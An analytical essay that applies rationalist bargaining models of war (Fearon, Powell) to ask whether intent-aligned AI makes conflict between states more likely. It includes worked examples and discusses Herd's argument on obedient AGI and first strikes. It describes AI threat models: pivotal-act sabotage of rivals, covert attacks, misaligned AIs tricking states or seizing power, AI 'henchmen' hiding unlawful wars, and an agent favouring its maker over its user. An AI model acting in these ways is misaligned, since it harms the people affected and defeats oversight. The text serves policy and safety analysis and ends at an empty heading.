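# Does Intent Alignment Raise the Risk of War Among Human Principals?

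## What intent alignment is, and why wars happen

An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its operator wants. AI safety researchers value intent alignment mainly as a protection against AIs that pursue goals of their own. It gives much less protection against the operators. Suppose two neighbouring states, A and B, dispute a province. Each government has AIs that read its intelligence reports, draft its negotiating positions and plan its troop movements, and these AIs carry out its orders faithfully. A's cabinet asks for a plan to seize the province, B's asks for a plan to hold it, and both get good plans. The two countries may be about to fight, even though no AI has disobeyed anyone or malfunctioned.

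States with loyal AIs in place of human staff officers might be more likely to go to war, less likely, or about as likely. To work out which, we need to define the AIs' loyalty precisely and explain why states fight at all.

### Trying to do what the operator wants

Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) gives the usual definition of intent alignment. An AI is aligned with an operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano compares it to a human assistant who is working as hard as possible for H. The assistant may misread an instruction or overlook a harmful side effect and still count as aligned. Similarly, an AI that buys apples because it believes H likes them, when H prefers oranges, is mistaken but still aligned. More knowledge would make the AI a better assistant, but would not make it more aligned.

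Competence is therefore separate from intent alignment, and this matters in a dispute between states. Intent alignment rules out an AI that deliberately misleads its own cabinet, but an AI that sincerely serves A's cabinet may still forecast that the province will fall in a week when the fighting would last a year.

The definition also doesn't require that what H wants be good. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "thin" reading of alignment. On the "thick" reading, an aligned AI must also do what is good or beneficial. The thick reading corresponds to value alignment, which means that an AI acts on good or widely shared values, even against an operator's orders. When A's cabinet orders the seizure of the province, a value-aligned AI might refuse. An intent-aligned AI might warn the cabinet about casualties and ask whether it wants to go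 ahead, but would write the plan if the cabinet confirmed the order.

Some critics want an AI's values to come from a society instead of from an operator or a moral theory. The essay *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk* argues for alignment with democratically determined values because they have broad support. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people; "x-risk" is the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.) This kind of alignment would restrain a reckless leader, but it would do less to prevent a war between A and B if both are democracies and each public sincerely believes that the province belongs to it.

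We have a practical reason to expect developers to aim for intent alignment, or something near it. Seth Herd (2024), in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, points out that developers of an AI that follows instructions don't have to specify human values precisely before they switch it on. Herd compares such an AI to a good employee. When asked for a report for the first time, the employee repeats back what it will contain and when it will be ready. The employee also doesn't arrange a holiday for the boss without asking, even when quite certain that the boss needs one. Herd's target is a little narrower than Christiano's, since the AI acts on what its principal means by an instruction and does not try to work out what the principal wants deep down. The difference matters little for the question of war, because in both cases the AI checks with its own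 principal and never with that principal's rival.

### Whose intent

Christiano admits that his definition is very imprecise, and finds "what H wants" even more troublesome than "trying". What one person wants is already hard to specify, and what a government wants is harder because we must first decide who H is.

In economics, a principal is the party an agent acts for, and writers on AI have borrowed the term. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano used the name "intent alignment" and described an AI that tries to do what "you" want. A few sentences later he spoke of what "we" want, and his example of failure was an AI that wants paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. Switching from "you" to "we" does no harm in that example, since no human side wants a world of paperclips. But A and B want different things for the province, and talking about what "we" want hides that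 conflict.

Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, think it very likely that no single AI can be maximally aligned with any two different people, because any two people have some conflicting desires. Their example is a person who asks for help building a bomb to use against others. An AI therefore probably can't escape the problem by serving everybody fully. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, similarly argues that under "single-single" alignment, which pairs one AI with one person, an AI that puts its own user first can act at the expense of everyone else, even when nobody is misusing it.

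The problem also arises within one country. Country A's military AI might answer to the president, the defence ministry, the firm that built it or the voting public. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists the developer, the deploying organisation, the operator and the end user as parties that may all have a claim on an AI agent's behaviour, and treats how to rank those claims as partly a governance choice that engineering cannot settle. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives an everyday example. A user asks a shopping agent for an item under $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. A military planning system could similarly favour its maker's missiles.

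An AI agent can betray the state by being loyal to its leader. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) use the term "AI henchmen" for government AI agents not designed to obey the law, and expect them to be more willing than human employees to follow unlawful orders. In Lawfare, they add that such agents have no innate fear of punishment. If A's president wants a war that the legislature has not authorised, an AI of this kind will help prepare for it and, if told to, help conceal it. The AI is perfectly intent-aligned with the president, but to the legislature it looks like a traitor.

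LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that we should ask for whom a system is aligned. A system can perform almost perfectly, and quite transparently, while advancing one group's goals at the expense of others. LaCroix counts everyone a system affects as one of its principals, so B's civilians would be principals of A's military AI. The usual, narrower sense fits the present question better. In that sense, a principal is the person, group or institution whose wishes the AI in fact serves. B's civilians are not principals in this sense, so A's AI can be fully aligned and still shell them.

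### Why fighting is a puzzle

A and B both want the province, and each side's AIs work for that side, but this does not yet explain why they go to war. The political scientist James Fearon showed why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Wars are costly, so whatever line the two armies end up holding, both countries would have done better to agree on that line beforehand and keep their soldiers and cities. An explanation of war therefore has to identify what stopped them from agreeing, and Fearon finds that several familiar explanations fail to do this. For instance, the absence of a world government explains why nothing prevents states from fighting, but not why they would choose an option that leaves them both worse off.

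In Fearon's model, two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1 that they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting also means that A loses a and B loses b, measured in the same units as the prize. On average, war is therefore worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B.

A settlement gives A a share x and leaves B with 1 − x. A prefers it to war if x is greater than p − a. B prefers it to war if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − b, that is, if x is less than p + b. Both sides therefore prefer any division between p − a and p + b to war. This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, so it is never empty as long as both sides lose something by fighting.

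If A has a probability p of 0.6 of winning a prize worth 100, and war costs each side 10, then war is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. B will therefore let A have up to 70 before it prefers to fight, and any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 is better than war for both. At 60, each side gets 10 more than it could expect from fighting, and together they save the 20 that war would have destroyed. In Fearon's illustration, two players divide $100, each with an even chance of winning a war that costs each of them $20, and the range runs from about $30 to about $70.

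Peace in this model need not be fair or free of threats. Suppose A starts with only 40 of the 100. A would rather fight than accept that, and B would rather hand over another 10 or more than be attacked. If A can make one final demand and knows B's costs, it will ask for 70 and B will give way. The terms depend on military strength. If A's chance of winning were 0.8 instead of 0.6, the range would run from 70 to 90, which is much worse for B but still better than war.

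In this model, then, differing goals alone do not produce war. The two states have opposing wishes about the prize, since every unit that A gains is one that B loses, but there is still a settlement that both prefer to war because both want to avoid the costs of fighting. AIs that faithfully serve A and B inherit both the quarrel over the province and the dislike of those costs. Similar goals do not guarantee peace either. Hammond and colleagues point to results in which capable AIs, each aligned and with arbitrarily similar objectives, still produce disastrous outcomes together. They also observe that truly zero-sum situations seem to be rare in the real world, while well-meaning people often slide into conflict. Anyone arguing that loyal AIs lead to war therefore has to identify something that obstructs a bargain.

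The result does rest on assumptions. Fearon lists three, and thinks none of them very strong.

- There is a true probability that A would win, and both sides know that there is, even if their estimates of it differ.
- Neither side likes gambling for its own sake, so each would take a sure half of the prize over an even chance of all or nothing. Fearon likens a leader who fails this condition to a compulsive gambler, and mentions Hitler as a possible case.
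- The prize is divisible.

The argument also assumes that states see fighting and destruction as costs. It fails for a state that enjoys fighting, or that wants its enemy destroyed as an end in itself, because war is part of what such a state wants. Goals of that kind can eliminate the bargaining range, and an intent-aligned AI would serve them as faithfully as any others. The costs a and b are measured relative to the value of the prize, so if the prize were twice as valuable and the destruction the same, both would be half as large and the range would be half as wide.

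### Three ways to miss a deal

Two sides can fail to agree on a settlement that both would prefer to war. One reason is private information. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.8, it will not accept less than 70. If B puts A's chance at 0.5, it will not give more than 60, so no figure satisfies both. This happens whenever A's estimate of its own chances exceeds B's estimate of them by more than the combined costs as a share of the prize.

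Fearon also explains why the two sides would disagree about their odds. Two rational parties with the same evidence should come to the same estimate, so if they disagree, one of them must know something that the other does not, perhaps about a weapon or an ally's intentions. Both would gain by sharing this information, but each also wants a better deal, and so has a reason to exaggerate its strength, or to hide it when disclosure would spoil an attack. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, for example, Russian leaders felt almost certain that they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at about even, provided that Japan attacked at once. Japan had excellent intelligence on Russian weaknesses and knew how far its own army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it announced this, and explaining its plan of attack would have ruined the plan.

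War can follow even when both sides agree about their relative strength, if one of them is unsure how much the other minds fighting. Suppose again that p = 0.6 and A's costs are 10, and that A thinks war is equally likely to cost B 10 or 35. A demand for 70 is safe, since B accepts it in either case. A demand for 95 succeeds if B's costs are 35 and brings war if they are 10. On average, the larger demand is worth 72.5 to A (half of 95, plus half of the 50 that war is worth), compared with 70 for the safe one. A rational A will therefore make the larger demand and accept an even chance of war. Fearon proves more generally that if A's own costs are low enough, its best demand always carries some risk of war.

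B cannot remove the risk by announcing that its costs are 10, because it would make the same announcement if they were 35. In July 1914 the German foreign secretary, Jagow, wrote that he expected "some blustering" from St Petersburg. Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia, but the warning had little effect. To be believed, a state has to do something it would not do if it were bluffing, such as mobilising troops, and such steps make war more likely.

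Commitment problems can arise even when nobody is hiding anything. In a commitment problem, the sides fail to agree because one of them would later gain by breaking its promise and both know it. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers in a place with no sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. States face a similar problem when striking first gives a large advantage. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks and 0.45 if it waits for B to attack, and each side loses 10 by fighting, as before. A now needs at least 65 to leave B alone, while B will attack if A has more than 55. Under a treaty that splits the prize 60 to 40, both have a reason to strike. Both still prefer the treaty to the war they would get if neither had the advantage of surprise, but neither can trust the other to keep it.

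Fearon doubts that this pure form has caused many wars. The powers that fought in 1914 had been at peace for some time with the same military technology. He thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the bargaining range and so make the other obstacles harder to overcome. He thinks preventive war has mattered more historically. In a preventive war, a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later and cannot rely on what its rival promises today. Territory can raise a similar problem. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands from Finland, which he seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The islands alone might have been worth giving up for peace, but the Finnish government refused, largely because it feared that he would use them to press for more.

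Another explanation is that the two sides cannot split the prize. If the province must go whole to one state, A gets either 100 or nothing, and neither lies between 50 and 70. Fearon accepts the logic but finds this the least convincing of the three explanations, because states can pay each other or trade concessions on different issues. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba to avoid a war over it. States could also draw lots. A lottery that awarded A the province with probability 0.6 would give both sides the same chances as the war and save them 20. The loser of the draw would have to hand the province over peacefully, though, and if it would not, the problem is one of commitment. Fearon suspects that when leaders treat an issue as indivisible, domestic politics is usually the reason.

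Slantchev (2005), in *The Causes of War*, adds a fourth mechanism to Fearon's list, the costs of peace. If A and B must each spend heavily for years to deter the other, at a combined cost of more than 20, then on the figures above a single decisive war can look cheaper than any settlement. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Fearon had partly conceded this, since secrets and the lack of a world government are always present and most disputes end without fighting. The model is therefore more useful for judging whether a new technology makes the obstacles to a bargain larger or smaller than for forecasting any one war.

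### Error, and leaders who are not their countries

Fearon's article is about rational states that each act as a single person. He sets aside two other causes of war, without denying that they matter. One is error. Leaders may believe their own patriotic speeches, or the military situation may be so complicated that analysts with the same facts reach different forecasts. Fearon suspects that this second kind of error may cause more disagreement about relative strength than secrecy does. If secrecy were the main cause, a rival's refusal to back down should make a government less confident of victory, and diplomatic records should show leaders reasoning this way. He knew of no clear example. Christiano's distinction between an AI's motives and its ability matters here, because a loyal AI could reduce the confusion or add to it, depending on whether its judgement was good or poor.

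The other cause is a leader whose interests differ from the country's. A leader may enjoy the gains from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Fearon calls such mechanisms very important empirically, though he does not explore them. In the model, A both receives the prize and bears the full cost of 10. An AI will have a principal like A only if somebody arranges for it to serve the whole country. That AI would count the full 10 when it advised on war, while an AI that served the president would count only the part the president cares about.

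## The argument that obedient AIs lead to war

Seth Herd expects developers to build AGIs that follow instructions, and fears that their success could be disastrous. Herd's essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) argues roughly as follows.

1. The first AGIs will do what the people in charge of them order.
2. Nobody will use an early AGI to stop everyone else from building one.
3. AGI will therefore spread to more and more people.
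4. Whoever attacks first will probably win.
5. Sooner or later, somebody will order an attack.

Herd thinks extinction or permanent dystopia could follow if vicious people order their AGIs to attack while better people still hope for peace. He invited readers to refute the argument, and he changed his mind about part of it within two days of posting.

### Taking orders, and stopping rivals

Herd expects AGIs to be built to obey partly because, he argues, the people who run AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to the average of humanity's. The relative ease of building obedient AIs would give them an excuse to do what they already wanted. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, he adds that an AI can be very profitable without sharing its customers' values, because its owner can instruct it to serve them within certain limits.

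However, developers currently aim for a mixture of obedience and other targets. Herd's *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025) lists four training targets: predicting text, following instructions, refusing harmful requests and solving hard problems. Herd says his biggest update was accepting that obedience will probably come mixed with other targets. Anthropic, for example, seeks a compromise between obedience and ethics in its Claude models. But refusals last only as long as whoever controls the model wants them to. A commenter on the 2024 essay points out that people can easily turn an openly released value-aligned model into an intent-aligned one without much loss of ability, and a government with its own copy of a model could presumably do the same. Herd's argument requires only that several powerful principals have obedient AGIs, which seems likely.

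His claim that nobody will stop the others is weaker. AI safety writers use the term "pivotal act" for a single large action that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous AGI. The usual example is burning all the GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. Herd assumes that AIs will take some time to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, so an early AGI could not send out microscopic robots to melt the chips. It would have to break into rivals' computers, sabotage their projects and then monitor the world for new ones. This might fail or start a nuclear war, and the people in charge might lack the nerve to try. The essay *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* observes that successful AI labs do not seem to support the idea. One reader of that essay asks what the team should do after melting the chips, since every government on Earth would then consider it an enemy.

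Another commenter on Herd's essay saw a contradiction in it. To win, the first attacker must be able to keep everyone else from building an AI that could displace it. The attack is then itself a pivotal act, so such acts cannot be as difficult as the essay claims. Herd answered that an act can succeed and still be difficult and bloody. People may therefore put it off until it is bloodier still, and the person who finally carries it out may be the worst person to do it. This answer makes the argument consistent only if early AGIs are too weak to shut down rivals without unacceptable harm, AGI then spreads, and surprise attack becomes decisive only afterwards.

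Herd himself abandoned the claim after two days of discussion. He now thought that the first groups to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one, before others had AGIs capable of full recursive self-improvement (in which an AI redesigns itself, and each version is better at designing the next). This gave him most reason to fear an earlier war with fewer participants, started by a leading project or government. For example, if country A's project were ahead, A might sabotage country B's data centres, sincerely believing that this would prevent a worse war later.

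If nobody makes such an attempt, whether AGI spreads depends partly on governments. In *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (2025), Herd argues that states will try to keep AGI from others once they see it as a source of power. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, yet they cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. By Herd's account, the American government slowed the spread of nuclear weapons dramatically and that of missile technology moderately, but failed to control cryptography. Like cryptography, AGI is software that people can copy, and it would be especially hard to control if it needed little computing power.

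### Would the first attacker win?

The most important claim is that whoever attacks first probably wins. Herd imagines someone who tells an AGI to hide, build factories that can build more factories, and use them to improve its intelligence and invent weapons. The AGI could do this underground or, if necessary, far from Earth, until it had a method of attack that its principal found acceptable.

Herd likens the situation to a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which each player does better by attacking whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if nobody attacked. The game is played only once, because the losers get no later round in which to retaliate. Herd's argument depends on either a principal who prefers victory to peace or enough mutual fear to have the same effect. If A's cabinet would rather live beside B than win by destroying it, attacking is not A's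 best move as long as it trusts B to hold back. The cabinet might still attack out of fear, but reassurance could prevent that.

In the bargaining model, a large enough advantage from surprise makes peace impossible. Suppose that whoever strikes first wins a prize worth 1 with probability f, and that war harms each side by c. Each side then needs at least f − c to leave the other alone. The two shares cannot add up to more than 1, so a peaceful division exists only if f is no greater than ½ + c. If that harm is 0.1, peace is impossible once the first striker's chance of winning exceeds 60%; if it is 0.45, the threshold is 95%. A bargain is hardest to reach when f is high and c is low. Herd's attacker has a high f and perhaps a low c, since it wins by surprise and can choose the least violent method that works.

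Eli Tyre's *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, which Herd cites in support, sets out what the technology would have to be like. There must be at least one way of fighting that meets two conditions:

- It favours the attacker over the defender, or it favours the more intelligent side over the side with more resources.
- A principal can develop and use it cheaply or quietly.

Tyre illustrates the contrast between intelligence and resources with two AIs commanding fleets of drones, one with a "smartness" of 150 and the other of 100, and asks how many extra drones the weaker AI would need to match the other. Resources matter most if it needs a few, but if it needs a thousand times as many, even a small lead in intelligence could be fatal to everyone else. The argument includes a condition about cost and secrecy because governments might be able to enforce a ban on a weapon that requires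 rare materials and conspicuous factories. Nuclear weapons require scarce uranium, and only about nine states have them. Tyre thinks there would be very little hope of stopping their spread if anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through some metal between two sheets of glass.

If the conditions do not hold, many roughly equal AIs could defend the world against the strongest of them, provided it was not too far ahead and the AIs did not collude. Tyre expects the conditions to hold, because a defender has to be ready everywhere, while an attacker can choose where to attack and needs only one weak point. Even if defence has the advantage when the first AI scientists and engineers arrive, the next generation may invent something that reverses it within months. Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, add that defensive AIs must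 work within the law while hostile ones need not. They recommend several layers of defence, so that one layer can stop what another misses, but conclude that the balance between attack and defence remains uncertain.

One of Tyre's readers objected that this reasoning proves too much, since Russia could choose among many ways of attacking Ukraine and still could not crush it. German submarines severely disrupted Allied shipping in the Atlantic, but winning there would not have won the war. Tyre replies, while admitting that he is not sure, that attackers usually want to take what their victims have rather than annihilate them, and that history may seem balanced because one-sided conflicts end quickly or never begin.

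The objection has force. Choosing the battlefield helps an attacker only if victory there decides the whole war.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for Herd. They strongly favour attack, yet no nuclear state has tried to win by striking another first, largely because the victim could retaliate. A first strike would be decisive only if it destroyed the enemy's ability to retaliate. Tyre notes that submarines preserve that ability, and suggests that machine learning might one day locate them.

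Critics of Herd's essay also doubted that rapid growth would favour the attacker, because defenders would have AGIs too, and probably more resources. Herd replied that the most ruthless principal would be the first to go all out, while more responsible ones hesitated to turn the moon into an arms factory. That is plausible if the ruthless principal can stay hidden long enough, but nobody yet knows how well AIs could search for a hidden project.

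### How long a handful could coexist

After the discussion, Herd concluded that humanity could survive with a handful of superintelligent AIs under the control of a few governments, but not indefinitely unless the AIs found new ways to coordinate. Both the number of principals and the length of time matter. Suppose each principal has a 1% chance per year of ordering a catastrophic attack, independently of the others. With three principals, the chance of at least one attack is about 26% over ten years and 78% over fifty. With fifty principals, it is over 99% within ten years.

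The assumption of independence may be too pessimistic. One commenter argued that each additional nuclear power strengthens deterrence, because all the others would naturally ally against an aggressor. That argument holds only if the others survive the first strike, so it depends on the same question about surprise attack.

Herd's remaining hope is that the first people to talk to a superhuman AGI will see the danger. They would declare a worldwide moratorium on further AGI development, share the benefits to win over other governments, and enforce the ban with as little force as possible. They would then use their obedient AGI to work out how to build one with good values.

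### Speed, and power that outlasts its first owners

John Nay's *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction*, which argues for AIs aligned with democratically determined values, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the first attacker wins. People have conflicting intentions, so the AIs loyal to them will too. These AIs will act far too quickly for courts, legislatures or diplomats to settle the conflicts, which are then likely to spiral out of control. Nay doesn't think AIs could settle them instead, because the people affected would not all accept an AI's authority.

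One reader replied that ordinary intentions include an unspoken wish not to disrupt society. Nay answered that many people do want to disrupt it, or to harm others. He is surely right, but rivals with conflicting intentions can still prefer a settlement to war. Speed matters if it leaves them no time to negotiate one. Even then, a loyal AI would slow down if its principal asked, and rival AIs might draft a settlement for their principals to approve. Nay's argument is strongest where each principal fears that pausing would let the other get ahead.

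Obedience may also be dangerous over a much longer period. An AI far more capable than any person gives great power to whoever it obeys. Its first operators may use that power well, but power may corrupt them, and eventually others will replace them. Laws can limit what a leader may do with the AI, but the AI will not resist a leader who ignores them. Several operators might deter one another, though deterrence would be harder than with nuclear weapons, whose use crosses an obvious line, because an AI could attack covertly and deniably.

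On this view, misaligned AI is mainly a danger during the transition to AGI and stops being one once developers learn to align it, while the danger from obedient AI lasts as long as such AI exists. Abuse is not necessarily inevitable. If the risk stays at 10% per decade, the chance of a catastrophe within a century is about 65%, but if it starts at 10% and halves every decade, the chance of a catastrophe ever happening is about 19%. The long-term risk therefore depends heavily on whether institutions improve. Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, warns that even if people knew how to control a superintelligent AI, they would still lack the political institutions to prevent its abuse. Boaz Barak is more hopeful about the technology, but he also holds, in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), that AIs that follow our intentions do not guarantee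 a good outcome.

### More dangerous than what?

These writers compare obedient AI with different alternatives. Nay mainly compares it with AI that serves a whole society's values, but also suggests that solving intent alignment might leave us worse off than not solving it. Herd is more concerned with how many principals have AGI. There are at least four distinct baselines: a world with no advanced AI, one with equally capable but misaligned AI, one with AI that can refuse orders, and one in which a single principal has all the obedient AI.

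Suppose A and B dispute a province worth 100, and war would cost each side 10. With human staffs, whoever strikes first would have a 55% chance of winning. If both sides had loyal AIs, which are better than humans at planning surprise attacks, that chance would rise to 80%. If the AIs refused to plan attacks, it would fall back to 55%. If only A had loyal AIs, A would have a 95% chance of winning, whoever struck first.

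| World | Least A would accept | Least B would accept | Is there a peaceful division? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal AIs on both sides | 70 | 70 | No |
| No advanced AI | 45 | 45 | Yes |
| AIs that refuse to plan attacks | 45 | 45 | Yes |
| Loyal AIs on A's side only | 85 | 0 | Yes, on A's terms |
| Misaligned AIs | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on the AIs' goals |

In this example, loyal AIs make war more likely than it would be without advanced AI, mainly because of their capability. Any invention that raised the first striker's chances to 80% would do the same. Obedience lets the cabinets use that capability. It can also raise the risk in its own right, because human officers sometimes resign, leak plans or refuse orders, and an obedient AI would not.

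The comparison with AIs that can refuse isolates the effect of obedience, since the AIs are equally capable in both cases. The harm that obedience appears to do in this example depends on what the AIs are good at. Suppose they were better at defence, so that a first striker won only 40% of the time. Each side would then accept as little as 30, and the range of peaceful divisions would be four times as wide as with human staffs. If the AIs refused all military work, both countries would lose that protection.

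If the AIs are misaligned, what the cabinets want is no longer a good guide to what will happen. The AIs might sabotage A's attack, trick both countries into fighting, or seize power from both. A takeover could even prevent the war over the province, but that wouldn't make misalignment safer.

If only A has loyal AIs, B does better to give way than to fight, which keeps the peace but leaves A dominant. If only one actor in the world had such AIs, it might become a de facto world government. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a private company the least likely to get that far, because the company's own government starts with far more hard power and could take control of the company. A government project does not face this constraint. However, other countries may foresee this outcome, and B might attack before A's AIs are finished.

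## Shifts in power and preventive war

Suppose A and B are evenly matched today, but A's loyal AIs are a year from completion and B has none. B's cabinet expects that A could then take the province whenever it likes. A offers a treaty promising not to, and both governments would prefer this to war. B may still attack, because it will soon have no way to punish A for breaking the promise.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in power must be to make the declining state fight. In his model, two states divide a benefit that arrives every period, forever. A two-period version has the same mechanism and simpler arithmetic.

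### When waiting is worse than war

The province yields benefits worth 1 now and w later. A wins a war with probability p1 if the two fight now and with a higher probability, p2, if they fight later. The winner keeps the province from then on. War reduces each side's payoff by c, whenever they fight it.

If B fights now, it wins benefits worth 1 + w with probability 1 − p1, and it loses c whether or not it wins. Fighting now is therefore worth (1 − p1)(1 + w) − c to B.

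A can try to compensate B for waiting, but it can give B at most the whole of today's benefit, which is worth 1. Later, A will be stronger and will make a final demand that leaves B with (1 − p2)w − c, the same as B would get from a war. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + (1 − p2)w − c to B.

The cost of war appears in both amounts and cancels. B pays it as destruction if it fights now, and as worse terms if it waits, because A knows how much B would give up to avoid fighting. B therefore fights now if

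w(p2 − p1) > p1.

The left side is what B later loses from the shift in power, and the right side is the most A can give B today beyond what B could expect from fighting.

Let w = 4, p1 = 0.5 and c = 0.2. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.2 = 2.3 to B. If A's chance of winning will rise only to 0.6, B can get up to 1 now and 0.4 × 4 − 0.2 = 1.4 later, for a total of 2.4. B therefore waits if A gives it at least nine-tenths of today's benefit. If A's chance will rise to 0.95, B can expect only 0.05 × 4 − 0.2 = 0 later. Even if A gives B all of today's benefit, waiting is worth only 1 to B, so it fights. With these values, A can keep B from fighting only if p2, A's later chance of winning, is at most 0.625.

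The war is wasteful, since an even split in both periods would give each side 2.5 instead of 2.3. But once A's chance of winning rose to 0.95, A could get 2 by respecting the split or 0.95 × 4 − 0.2 = 3.6 by attacking. B can foresee this, so it would not rely on even a sincere promise from A.

If the cost of war rises to 2 and p2 stays at 0.95, the condition above is still met, since 1.8 is more than 0.5, but it no longer applies. It assumes that A can push B down to the value of a later war, which is now 0.2 − 2 = −1.8. The most A can demand is the whole province, which leaves B with 0. Waiting is therefore worth up to 1 to B, while fighting now is worth 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, so B waits.

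| Cost of war | A's later chance of winning | Fighting now is worth | Waiting is worth at most | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 2.4 | Wait |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 2.3 | 1 | Fight |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1 | Wait |

This last result depends on how B expects A to treat it. If A might later expel or kill B's people, surrender would be worse than losing the province. If B valued its later prospects at −1, waiting would be worth 0, and B would fight even at a cost of 2.

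A state that is already weak has little reason to start a preventive war. With w = 4, the condition cannot hold once p1 reaches 0.8, because B's chances of winning are then too low for fighting to be worthwhile. For a shift of a given size, the danger is greatest when the declining state is much stronger today, because it then has the best chance of winning.

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. In Powell's endless version, the declining state makes the offers, so it keeps whatever peace saves, and the cost of war counts against fighting. If war destroys a share d of the benefits, very patient states fight when the odds shift by more than d/(1 − d) from one period to the next. This threshold is about 11 percentage points when d is 0.1, and no shift is large enough when d is 0.5. Suppose d is 0.1 and A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 95%. If this happened in one year,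 the states would fight. If it were spread evenly over nine years, the odds would shift by only 5 points a year, and B could accept slightly worse terms each year instead of fighting.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that theories of this kind do not explain how fighting solves the problem, unless it totally destroys one state. This difficulty does not appear in the two-period model because the winner keeps the province for good. A raid on A's data centres might delay its AIs by only a year, and B would then face the same choice again.

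### Decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. In the model, this means p2 is close to 1 and stays there.

Several routes might lead there. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, bring together five papers on the subject for the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. One contributor, Karl Mueller, lists four powers that enthusiasts expect AGI to give a state:

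- attacks against which other states cannot protect themselves
- defences that would stop even a large nuclear strike
- explosive economic growth
- tools for manipulating a rival's political system.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of dominance. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most disputes but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons, whereas a "strategic monopoly" would remove that fear too. The paper compares a state that alone has superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

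The advantage could also grow without any new weapon. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) uses an economic model and repeated random simulations to study how an early lead in AGI could become permanent. Better AI raises output, the owner reinvests the proceeds in still better AI, and the gap widens. Rivals would have longer to respond to this than to a sudden breakthrough, but they might find it harder to tell when they had to act.

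A decisive advantage makes the commitment problem especially severe because it removes the usual reasons for keeping promises. States mostly honour agreements because they will need each other again and because third countries can punish cheating. If A could defeat everyone, neither reason would apply. A might offer B a generous share of the new wealth, which B would much prefer to nuclear war if it could count on receiving it. Many leaders also value power and independence for their own sake. They might reject a comfortable allowance that A could stop at any time, but accept a deal that gave them some control over the AIs. A might also build AIs that would refuse to conquer B, or the two states might let AIs enforce a treaty, if B could trust either arrangement.

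Some concessions would themselves shift the balance of power, as the Finns feared in 1939. Powell also cites Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967, and finds that bargaining fails if a single concession shifts that balance sharply enough. Advanced AI chips could present the same difficulty. If B handed over its best chips to avoid war, A could use the added computing power to pull further ahead.

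### A lead that its owner can use

A's lead in AI gives it power over B only if A's leaders can direct the AIs. AIs that refused to help conquer a neighbour could make A rich without changing the odds of a war of conquest. If the AIs ignored orders, A's leaders could not use them against B. Intent-aligned AIs would neither refuse nor ignore an order to attack B.

Suppose B thinks that A's new AIs will obey with probability q. If they obey, A's chance of winning a war rises to 0.95. If they don't, A's chance stays at 0.5 and nothing worse happens. With a war cost of 0.2, waiting is worth up to 1 + 1.8(1 − q) to B, so B attacks if q is above about 0.28. B might therefore tolerate A's project while A's engineers are struggling to control their AIs, but attack once the engineers succeed.

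The assumption that nothing worse happens is optimistic. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state endangers everyone if it loses control of a highly capable AI, and endangers its rivals if it keeps control. On that view, B has a reason to stop A's project in either case, but the remedies differ. A also fears losing control, so the two governments could work together to reduce that danger. If B fears what A will order the AI to do, only a change in A's intentions or powers can reassure B.

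B must also consider who in A would give the orders. Mueller notes that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control and use an AGI that an American company had built. Such doubts would lower q and reduce the pressure to strike. If the American government then took over the company, perhaps to make its AI safer, Chinese leaders might see a greater threat.

### Deterrence by sabotage

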